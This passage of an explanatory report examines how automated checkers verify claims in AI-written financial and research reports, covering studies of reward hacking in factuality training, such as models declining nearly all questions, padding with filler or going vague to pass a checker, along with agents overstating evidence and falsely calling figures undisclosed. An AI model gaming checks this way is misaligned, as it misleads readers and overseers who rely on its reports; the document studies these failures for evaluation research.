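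| Forecast | Revenue will reach $500 billion in fiscal 2027 | The growth required (9.6% a year from 2025) and, later, the result | Whether the forecast is reasonable today |
| Judgment | Apple had a strong year | Any standard that the report states | Which standard to use |
| Contested definition | Costs rose 5.7% | The figure under each listed definition | Which definition the writer meant |
| Choice of baseline | Net income rose 19.5% | Growth from other baselines | Which comparison is fair |
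| Omission | A summary leaves out the lower tax bill | Whether items on a required list appear | What belongs on the list |
| Count over many records | Most customer reviews are positive | The count, once each review has a label | Whether the labels are right |

A program can check some causal claims by arithmetic, such as "Net income grew faster than pre-tax income because the tax rate fell." If Apple's tax rate had stayed at 24.1%, its net income would have grown 7.5%, the same as its pre-tax income. But no calculation on the income statement can show why customers bought more phones.

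When the definition of a term such as "costs" is contested, a checker can compute the figure under each definition on a list and report which one matched. As with formulas, the developer should set the list before the program reads the number being checked.

A program can also recompute a growth rate from a different baseline. Apple's net income grew 19.5%, or about 7% if the baseline excludes the $10.7 billion effect of the European tax ruling. The program can report both rates, but an editor has to decide which one belongs in the headline.

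Forecasts can be checked later, but often only in part. In the study of company promises, Kannan and colleagues had people sort the 1,000 claims by how directly later evidence could verify them. They judged 28.2% to be directly verifiable, such as a product launch with a date and a country; 57.1% to be indirectly verifiable, such as "We aim to expand into international markets"; and 14.7% to be aspirations with no clear test.

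Using later filings, the annotators judged that companies had delivered on 36.9% of the claims and partly delivered on 29.6%. They found 3.8% broken or reversed and could not settle 29.7%. The low share of broken promises does not show that companies are reliable, because the annotators did not count a promise as broken when later filings did not mention it. The researchers also chose filings that contained letters from founders or chief executives, which tend to contain many aspirations.

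Omissions are also difficult to check, because a checker that starts from the sentences in a report has nothing to examine when one is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes written by AI, found the same weakness in LLM judges. Scoring how much of the source a note covers can reveal omissions, but invented statements don't lower that score, so they need a separate check. A fixed program could check the coverage of financial summaries by requiring revenue, net income and any large one-off item, but a person has to write the list of required items.

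### Counts that require reading every record

A claim such as "Most reviews are positive" looks like ordinary counting, but the database has no column for "positive". Somebody has to read each review first. Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Evergreen*, describe a system that divides this work between a language model and a program. For the claim "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality", it works in three steps:

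1. A language model translates the claim into a query.
2. A language model reads the reviews one at a time and answers a narrow question about each: does it complain about poor service?
3. An ordinary program counts the complaints at each location and checks that every count is at least two.

For each location, the program tests whether at least two reviews complain about service.

The system doesn't always have to read every review. One review that mentions vegan options disproves "The reviews do not mention any vegan options". For a claim about a majority, the system can read reviews in random order and stop once the sample settles the question at a chosen error rate. Stopping early cut costs by a factor of 9.5 in one test. But a sample can miss a rare counterexample, so a claim about "all" reviews may pass even if one review contradicts it.

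Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations, half of them unsupported. Each dataset held between about 1,200 and 3,200 records. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses unsupported claims or flags supported ones:

| Method | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evergreen with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
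| Evergreen with Qwen3-VL, a cheaper model | 0.87 | $0.18 |
| Models that write and run their own code (best version) | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading as many records as fit in its input | 0.81 | $0.95 |

With Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged two supported ones. Checking 50 such claims at $5.05 each would cost about $250, compared with $9 for the cheaper model.

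Close rankings and exact counts remain difficult to check. One claim was that 776 customers in a set of 2,687 conversations had complained about poor driver behavior. When Opus read every record, about 96% of its labels matched the reference on average. At that rate, about 107 of the 2,687 labels would be wrong, and Opus would reproduce a correct count of 776 only if the errors in each direction canceled out.

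The reference has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues could not read every record by hand, so they ran their own queries using majority votes from three strong models. A researcher who checked 104 of these labels agreed with 98% of them. That level of agreement is enough to support "most reviews are positive", but disagreement on 2% of 2,687 records would affect about 54 of them, so 776 may not be the exact count.

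The researchers also gave all the systems numerical thresholds for vague words, such as at least 10% for "common". The test therefore doesn't show how well Evergreen would choose its own thresholds.

### Are the unchecked claims as accurate as the checked ones?

The best available evidence suggests that unchecked claims are less accurate than checked ones. Low coverage therefore probably does more harm than it would if the checked claims were a fair sample. The evidence comes from Kosmos, an AI system that analyzes a dataset and searches the scientific literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on what it found.

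Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to judge them. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. Overall, they supported 79.4% of the statements. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

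| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets data and literature together | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A program that reruns code could check many of the data-analysis statements but few of the syntheses. If it covered exactly the 55 data-analysis statements, it would report an accuracy of 85.5%, while the other 47 statements would be only 72% accurate. A reader who applied the 85.5% figure to the whole report would be too optimistic, especially about the syntheses, which often contain the conclusions that people remember.

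With only 19 syntheses, the true share of supported ones could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. All the statements came from three reports that Kosmos's developers chose as representative. A scientist's analysis may also differ from Kosmos's because the scientist reasonably chose a different method, so "refuted" does not always mean that Kosmos miscalculated.

An independent test shows how a correct calculation can lead to a weak conclusion. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, examined three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed in radiation biology. They recalculated each result and then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes, to see how often chance would do as well:

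| Kosmos's proposal | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation | correlation of −0.40 across four cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
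| A set of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns | ranking score of 0.613 (0.5 is chance) in 248 patients | 1.7% |

OGT and CDO1 belong to the same hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that the CDO1 result was well supported, the 12-gene result uncertain and the DNA-repair result false. They called the 12-gene result uncertain because 37% of the random sets performed as well as the 12 genes on a second measure of how strongly the genes separated high-risk from low-risk patients.

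A checker that only recomputed the correlations could have verified the OGT figure without showing that a third of random genes would do as well. The comparison with random genes can also be recomputed exactly if the program records its random seed, so a program can test part of a scientific judgment when a person supplies a suitable baseline.

Four cell lines are too few to prove the DNA-repair hypothesis false, so "unsupported" would be a more accurate verdict. The CDO1 finding may also be weaker than it looks. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data that Kosmos had analyzed, and 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is 39 genes. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, the correlation could be due to chance. Testing CDO1 on new cell lines would settle the question in a way that rerunning the original calculation can't.

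## Can a report pass the check by being vague?

A vague report can pass if the score counts only the figures the checker can recompute. Suppose a report on Apple contains ten figures, two of them wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. If the writer replaces the two wrong figures with "grew strongly", the checker skips those sentences and the accuracy rises to 100%. The new version has two fewer errors, but it no longer gives the size of two of the changes.

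After the switch, coverage drops from 100% to 80% only if the checker still counts "grew strongly" as a claim. A checker that finds claims by searching for digits would find eight, check all eight and report full coverage.

The incentive can also lead writers to leave out correct figures. Adding a figure raises a report's expected accuracy only if that figure is more likely to be right than the average figure already there. If a report has 8 out of 8 figures correct, a ninth can lower its score but not raise it. A writer who cared only about the score would publish only the figure they were most sure of.

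A report can also raise its score by padding. Adding ten correct but trivial figures would bring the original report to 18 out of 20, or 90%, without fixing either error. *Core* (2024), a paper on measuring the accuracy of generated text, points out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

### Honest, learned and deliberate vagueness

A model might write "Revenue grew strongly" because it is uncertain of the figure, because training rewarded such sentences, or as a deliberate way to avoid the check. The sentence alone doesn't show which, so researchers have to compare the model's outputs under different conditions. If the cause is uncertainty, the model should be vague mainly about figures it would otherwise get wrong. If it is a learned habit, the vagueness should depend on how developers scored the training answers. If it is deliberate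 avoidance, the vagueness should be more common when the model has information about the checker than when it doesn't.

Honest imprecision can improve a text. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by nearly two decades. "The telescope has taken pictures of such planets" would have been true and still informative.

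Models do not seem good at making their claims suitably vague without help. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to make its claims less specific until they were likely to be true. It often replaced names with "someone" or "something", and its vagueness did not match its uncertainty. A model that has a filing in its input also has less reason to be unsure of a figure than one answering from memory.

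### What models learn from accuracy scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If vague or short answers score higher, the model can start to produce more of them without intending to avoid a check.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds five training methods meant to make models more accurate. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which beats declining only when *p* is above two thirds. A model that can answer few of the questions correctly therefore scores highest by declining nearly all of them. Models did so in every run that used the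 learning rate from the released code or skipped a preparatory training stage.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers that tries to block such shortcuts. A tool called VeriScore uses language models to split each answer into claims and compare them with web search results. With *T* for the number of claims and *F* for the number that the search results support, the reward is

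*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*,

where *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Each term blocks a different shortcut:

- *F*/(*T* + 1) discourages unsupported claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero and slightly favors longer answers, since one correct claim out of one scores 0.5 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98.
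- λ log(1 + *F*) discourages short answers by rewarding supported detail. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.
- μ*B* discourages true but irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law.

Vagueness still raises the reward in the ten-figure report. With two wrong figures, the first term is 8/11, or 0.73. Replacing them with "grew strongly" raises it to 8/9, or 0.89, if VeriScore ignores the vague sentences. The detail term stays the same because *F* is 8 in both versions. If VeriScore treats the vague sentences as claims and marks them as supported, the first term is 10/11, the same as for a report with ten correct figures.

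A model with eight correct figures also has little incentive to add an uncertain ninth. The first term becomes 9/10 if the new figure is right and 8/10 if it is wrong, compared with 8/9 if it is left out. Adding the figure is worthwhile only if it has more than an 89% chance of being right. At λ = 0.1, the largest weight that Chen and colleagues tried, the threshold is still about 80%, assuming that log means the natural logarithm and the preference term does not change.

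They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
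| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed, although Chen and colleagues warn that it can. The number of supported claims rose, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse. When the researchers added the detail term, the model inflated both scores with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Their main model leaves out the detail term and uses the preference term.

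An earlier training stage did reduce detail. For each question, the researchers had the original model write ten answers, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest share of supported claims. The model's share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Choosing the most accurate answer may favor answers that say less, although this stage also taught the model to reason at length before answering, which could have changed its answers too.

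Amatya and colleagues then trained the same Llama model with all five methods, and none of the resulting models was clearly better than the original on common tests. They found that the reward from Chen and colleagues increases as an answer gains true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. About 36% of the biographies from the model trained with that reward contained filler, but the range across all the models that wrote at length was 36% to 46%. A model could therefore exploit the reward by adding filler, though these results don't show that training made filler more common.

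Another method, FAITH, taught the model to be brief. It trains the model on short questions and accepts an answer if the reference answer contains it, so one word is often enough. When asked for biographies, the trained model made 0.6 checkable claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the original model. It still had the highest average accuracy, 37% against 35%.

A third method, FLAME, produced a small real example of the change from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 8. On 1,000 short questions, the original model answered 188 and got 34 right, an accuracy of 18.1% on the questions it attempted. After FLAME training, it answered 149 and got 32 right, so its accuracy rose to 21.5% even though it gave two fewer correct answers.

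These comparisons used one small model and less training than the original papers, so they may underestimate the methods. They are better evidence about how the scoring works. VeriScore counted irrelevant claims toward accuracy, and removing them lowered the accuracy of the longer answers by 4 to 15 percentage points.

Image captions provide clearer evidence that a model can learn to say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a captioning model using a single score from 0 to 10 that a language model gave each caption. The captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more omissions. This happened even though the scoring model's instructions were to reward coverage and to punish false claims more than omissions. When the scoring model had no reference caption to compare with, the captioning model's score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 out of 100. That measure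 combines correctness with completeness, so the drop does not distinguish wrong counts from missing ones.

### Would a numerical checker make models vaguer?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models deliberately avoid figures to get past a numerical checker. Such a test would have one model write reports from the same filings with and without the checker deciding what gets published, then count the figures in each version. The closest test involves people.

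Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organization, then published a check of that statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. The checked politicians reduced their incorrect statements by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. They made fewer statements in total, without making more correct ones, and a larger share of their statements were unverifiable.

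The larger share does not prove that the politicians became vaguer. If someone makes ten statements, two wrong and four unverifiable, and then drops the two wrong ones, the unverifiable share rises from 40% to 50% with no new vague statements. Mattozzi and colleagues nevertheless state in their introduction that fact-checked politicians turn to vague rhetoric, though their abstract says only that politicians may do so. Only ten politicians received a check, although a pilot study and an observational study gave similar results.

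Politicians worry about voters and their careers, but something else would have to make a model vague. Training could do this, and so could a loop that sends rejected sentences back for revision, because deleting the number is the easiest way to make a sentence pass. The model could also falsely state that the company did not disclose the figure. When Hall and colleagues sent VeriFin's rejections back to a model, neither response would have counted as a success, because the model had to answer with a number.

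### Conclusions that are too strong

Models that write research reports often make the opposite mistake and claim more than their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*, because the report turns mixed evidence into a firm conclusion. One report stated that a training technique fundamentally resolves the problem of differences between institutions' data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited papers showed that the technique reduces this problem and the risk to privacy without eliminating either.

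Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models at every step:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions and keeps any qualifications.
2. One agent searches each cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model sorts the evidence by topic, so that findings about speed, for example, sit next to other findings about speed.
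4. A judge compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and gives it a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence. The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each system across the four sets:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
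|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7% to 31.6% | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% to 27.4% | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7% to 54.0% | 2.7% to 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1% to 59.5% | 5.4% to 9.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2% to 73.0% | 11.6% to 23.0% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8% to 68.5% | 7.1% to 13.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0% to 93.4% | 22.5% to 35.4% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions with the same instructions as the judge. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. But of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, that person agreed on only 62%. If the same rate applied to the lowest result in the table, 22.7% would shrink to about 14%, not counting any overstatements the judge missed. The method also has an agent search every cited document for limitations, and a determined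 search will usually find some.

Part of the problem is that the agents did not read most of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone produced this drop. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

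Models also overstate when they only have to rephrase a sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The certainty changed in 30% to 49% of the outputs, depending on the model, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one medical test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. Here too, a language model judged the outputs, though it agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

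These findings do not rule out that a numerical checker would push writers toward vagueness, because no such checker decided which of these texts were published. A vague sentence can also overstate. "Costs are well under control" gives no figure but claims more than Apple's accounts support. A writer who replaces "rose 6.4%" with "grew strongly" removes the number a reader needs to judge whether "strongly" is fair.

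### Rewarding detail and punishing hedges

Scoring supported detail as well as accuracy penalizes omissions, but it also encourages padding. When Chen and colleagues raised λ to 0.1, unsupported claims increased along with supported ones, and the answers did worse when GPT-4o judged them. *Core* reduces padding by counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

A list of required figures removes the reward for vagueness more directly. If a report must contain ten figures and gets eight right, it scores 8 out of 10 whether the other two are wrong or missing. This encourages guessing, so errors need a penalty. With 1 point for a correct figure, 0 for a missing one and −*k* for a wrong one, stating a figure raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 80% for *k* = 4. The choice of *k* depends on how much worse an error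 is than a gap, which differs between a drug dose and a news summary.

Writers working from a list may neglect whatever is not on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy lists of criteria. Judges using the lists preferred the trained model, but similar judges without the lists preferred the original. According to the study, unlisted qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness can get worse even when the checker applies every criterion correctly. A list made up only of figures would have the same weakness.

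Developers can also withhold credit from statements that are almost impossible to get wrong. *SpecRL* (2026) does this for models that write formal specifications, which state what a program must do so that software can prove whether it does. A specification that requires nothing is always provable, so it can outscore a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* gives such specifications a reward of zero. A financial report's equivalent would be "Revenue changed during the year". "Grew strongly" is harder to handle because it has some content, and someone would have to decide how much content is enough to earn credit.

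*ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes hedging directly. A program counts words and phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "about", and allows one for every 90 words. It then multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1*n*), where *n* is the number of hedges above that allowance. A 180-word caption with five hedges has three too many and keeps 74% of its reward. Captions from a model trained with the penalty contained 0.89 hedges per 100 words, versus 1.75 without it. The number of false claims per caption hardly changed (1.52 with the penalty and 1.60 without).

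This penalty would work poorly on financial reports. It would count "about $62 billion" as a hedge, although a checker can test that phrase once someone sets a range for "about". It would miss "grew strongly", because neither word is on the list. It could also discourage a justified "may", which would add to the overstatement that Belem and colleagues found.

### The most precise statement the evidence permits

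A program can choose how specific each claim should be, instead of rewarding or punishing vagueness in general. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model split an answer into claims and write a less specific version of each. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports each version. The system keeps the precise version if it scores above a set threshold, uses the vaguer version if only that one scores high enough, and otherwise drops the claim. The researchers choose the thresholds on separate data.

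They tested this on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in answer to 2,280 questions. To measure how much specificity remained, they counted a precise claim as 1, a vaguer one as 0.6 and a dropped one as 0:

| Rule | Published claims that were supported | Specificity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 92.30% | 100% |
| Withhold doubtful answers | 98.25% | 62.92% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.77% | 92.46% |
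| Keep, make vaguer or delete | 98.65% | 93.81% |

Choosing claim by claim worked much better than withholding whole answers, but only slightly better than deleting claims. The published totals imply that the system deleted 620 claims and made only about 260 vaguer, so most of the improvement came from deletion.

The value of 0.6 also affects the thresholds. An unsupported claim loses 1 point in the overall score that Huang and colleagues use to set them. A precise claim with probability *p* of being right therefore scores 2*p* − 1 on average, and *p* must be above 80% for it to outscore a vaguer claim that is certain to be right. If a vaguer claim counted as 0.2, the threshold would be 60%. Readers of a financial report might well value "grew" at less than 0.6 of "grew 6.4%".

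Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows the possibilities instead of using a fixed value. "Born in London", for example, fits only a small fraction of all people. The same idea works for growth rates. Suppose a rate could be anything from −20.0% to 29.9% in steps of 0.1 points, which gives 500 values. "6.4%" leaves one of them, "at least 6% but less than 7%" leaves ten, and "grew" leaves 299. The score would fall sharply if a writer replaced "6.4%" with "grew", even if both were true. It could not rate "grew strongly" until someone defined "strongly".

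Jiang and colleagues add a statistical guarantee of accuracy. They ask a model the same question 100 times, group the answers, and write a claim that covers the most common group. They then broaden the claim to cover similar answers, using questions with known answers to determine how broad claims must be to be accurate often enough. The guarantee holds on average over similar questions, not for each claim. The method can also produce claims that contain almost no information. At a moderate confidence setting, a model trained on claims rewritten this way changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher setting, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate.

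These methods are meant mainly for claims that a model makes from memory or from incomplete evidence. When a report is based on a filing, the writer can usually do better by printing the correct figure, because a checker that rejects a growth rate of 7.5% has already computed the correct rate of 6.4%. If the source gives only rounded revenues, "more than 6%" is less precise but still testable, and a checker can require that form instead of "grew strongly".

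## What has checking found in financial reports?

In a research trial at Columbia University and New York University, checkers found few wrong claims in investment memos written by AI, but more than a third of the memos contained at least one. Evidence from ordinary business is much weaker. It includes a software vendor's survey and several faulty reports by consulting firms. A figure checker would have missed most of the known errors in those reports.

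### How the memo study worked

Luo and colleagues had four AI agents each write an investment memo on 30 large US companies for each of 12 quarters, for a total of 1,440 memos. For each memo, the agent could use only a bundle of official documents on that company and quarter, such as regulatory filings and earnings releases. The checker used the same bundle. The agents read about 294,000 tokens per memo and wrote 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

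| Agent | Model | Claims extracted | Claims per memo | Estimated cost per memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 22,757 | 63.2 | $1.51 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17,920 | 49.8 | $0.90 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17,416 | 48.4 | $0.20 |
| Qwen | qwen3.8-flash | 19,179 | 53.3 | $0.04 |

The checker extracted 77,272 claims and labeled each with the kind of check it needed. There were three main routes:

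- **Lookup:** for a value such as quarterly revenue, the checker searched the bundle for the matching entry.
- **Recalculation:** for a change, it recomputed the figure. One memo gave Apple's quarterly sales as $102.5 billion, up 7.9% from $94.9 billion. The checker's instructions were to recalculate the growth from the memo's own two values, then compare the values and the calculation with the official documents. The rounded values give 8.0%, so a checker has to allow for rounding to accept 7.9%.
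- **Text search:** for causes, management forecasts and descriptions, it looked for a supporting passage.

Each claim then received one of five verdicts. A memo that Codex wrote about Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores, contains all five:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Claims in this memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The documents agree | Operating income was $4.5 billion, up 8.5% | 14 |
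| Partially verified | Some figures match, or the evidence is inconclusive | Customer transactions were 400.4 million, up 7.6% | 11 |
| Unverified | The checker found no matching evidence | The average ticket (amount per purchase) was $89.11 | 4 |
| Refuted | The documents contradict the claim | Comparable sales growth was not disclosed | 7 |
| Not applicable | The statement has no factual value to check | The investment view is constructive | 11 |

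The labels "partially verified" and "unverified" both leave a claim unsettled, like an abstention. The checker returned a clear verdict on 21 of the 36 claims it could test in this memo, so coverage was 58%.

### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

Depending on the agent, the checker refuted between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. The share of memos better describes the risk to a reader who relies on a whole memo, because that reader doesn't know which claim is wrong.

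Small error rates add up because each memo makes many claims. If each of *n* claims has a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a memo contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Codex has an error rate of 1.77% per claim and averages 63.2 claims per memo. If errors are independent, the chance that a memo contains at least one is 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. For 95% of memos with 50 claims to be free of errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

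Only 133 of Codex's 360 memos (37%) contained a refuted claim, with an average of two or three in each. Codex's errors were therefore clustered rather than independent, and a reviewer who finds one in a Codex memo has reason to look for more. For Claude, the formula gives 47% and the observed share was 41%, so its errors were spread more evenly than Codex's.

The evidence of clustering is much stronger for Codex than for Claude. Luo and colleagues state in an appendix that "not applicable" claims do not count toward the error rate, so the *n* in the formula may be too high. If every memo had the same share of these claims as the Home Depot memo, the predictions would drop to about 58% for Codex and 39% for Claude, and only Codex's errors would still cluster.

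The ranking of the agents also depends on the measure. Codex had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of affected memos. It made 27% more claims per memo than Claude, which gave readers more information but also created more chances for error. The share of affected memos differed by only about four percentage points across the agents, even though a Codex memo cost more than 30 times as much as a Qwen memo.

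### False statements that a figure was not disclosed

Codex made 132 false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure, which account for at least a third of its refuted claims. The prompt may have encouraged these statements by telling the agents to say explicitly when information was not disclosed, instead of inferring it. That instruction is sensible, but it also makes it easy for an agent that fails to find a number to say that the company didn't disclose it. All four agents had the same prompt, so the instruction alone can't explain why Codex made so many of these statements.

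These errors can mislead a reader more than a wrong digit would. The Home Depot memo reports that quarterly sales rose 14.1% and that comparable (like-for-like) sales growth "was not disclosed", but the earnings release in the bundle put it at 0.8%. The quarter also had an extra week, which added about $2.5 billion of the $4.9 billion increase in sales (The Home Depot, 2026). The 14.1% is correct, but a reader who believes comparable growth was not disclosed will think the stores did far better than they did.

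The same memo helps explain the clustering. The checker refuted the statement about comparable sales in both the table and the conclusion, and it refuted the figure for sales per square foot twice, so two mistakes can produce four refuted claims. Correct figures also repeat, including the $39.7 billion of net sales, so there are fewer separate facts than the 77,272 claims.

### What the checker missed in the Home Depot memo

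Home Depot's accounts show errors in the memo that the checker did not count. The memo covers the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, and its table lists operating cash flow of $19.8 billion beside quarterly sales of $39.7 billion. The checker marked the cash flow Verified, but Home Depot reports $19,810 million as its cash flow for the full year. A reader could conclude that the company turned half of its sales into cash, when the share for the year was 12%.

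Under the heading "Latest Quarter Performance", the memo also gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. Each is larger than the company's total sales for the quarter. They add up to $153.2 billion, close to the full-year total of $159.5 billion, so they are almost certainly annual figures too. The checker marked all three claims partially verified. A rule that no part can exceed the whole, much like the accounting rules in FinVerBench, would have caught them without outside data.

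The memo's next sentence states that "no listed driver declined year over year", right after reporting that decor sales fell 0.3%. The checker also marked this claim partially verified.

The checker also found no evidence for a correct figure, the average ticket of $89.11. Luo and colleagues explain that the bundle has no directly matching figure, but Home Depot's release a year later lists $89.11 for that quarter. The checker may also have wrongly refuted sales of $556.90 per square foot. It refuted the figure in two sentences but gave it a partial match in the table. The researchers report that the checker sometimes compared a quarterly figure with full-year evidence, which could have happened here.

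One memo can't show how common these mistakes are, but they match the patterns that the researchers found when they read the refuted claims. They sorted the errors into four groups: time, unit, context and concept. Home Depot's accounts can illustrate each group, although only the first example is an error from the memo:

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The figure belongs to another period | Full-year cash flow of $19.8 billion in a table for one quarter |
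| Unit | The scale or unit is wrong | Sales of $39.7 million instead of $39.7 billion |
| Context | The figure covers a different part of the business | US comparable growth of 1.3% given for the whole company, which grew 0.8% |
| Concept | The figure measures something similar but different | Adjusted operating income of $4.6 billion reported as operating income, which was $4.5 billion |

The concept errors can be hard to detect because companies choose their own adjustments. Home Depot excludes the cost of writing down assets it acquired with other businesses from its adjusted figure. Another company might exclude different items from a figure with the same name, so the checker has to read each company's definition.

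### How reliable the verdicts are

People checked 200 of the refutations and confirmed 188 (94%). If the same share of all refutations is correct, excluding the mistaken ones would lower the share of affected memos by at most about seven percentage points, even if each were the only refutation in its memo. The refutations are therefore good evidence that the memos contained real errors.

The reliability of the "verified" verdicts is unknown, because the first version of the paper, dated November 4, 2026, has placeholders where the results of auditing them should be. The full-year cash flow in the Home Depot memo shows that a wrong claim can be marked "verified". Unverified claims can also contain errors. If an agent adds something to the memo from its memory of a later quarter, the bundle may contain nothing that contradicts it.

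The true share of memos with an error is therefore probably higher than the 37% to 41% that the checker found. But some of those errors may be trivial, because in the main figures a slightly wrong minor detail counts the same as a wrong profit. The researchers leave weighting errors by importance to future work.

They also suggest using the checker while an agent drafts a memo. The agent would revise each refuted or unverified claim using the evidence found, and a person would review any memo that still had problems after a set number of rounds. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the share of affected memos.

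### A checker that anyone can install

FinGPT, an open-source project on language models for finance, has built a figure checker into its research assistant, a browser extension. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* describes how it works. When the assistant answers a question with a figure that the tool supports, a "Validate" button appears. Clicking it starts three steps:

1. **Tag the claim.** The program records the company, accounting concept, period, unit, business segment and value. It chooses the concept from the official list of US accounting tags, so it cannot invent a tag, though it could still choose the wrong one.
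2. **Retrieve the reference value.** It looks up the value in a company's XBRL filing.
3. **Compare the two.** It marks the claim Verified, Mismatch, Skipped or Not Applicable and shows the filing it used.

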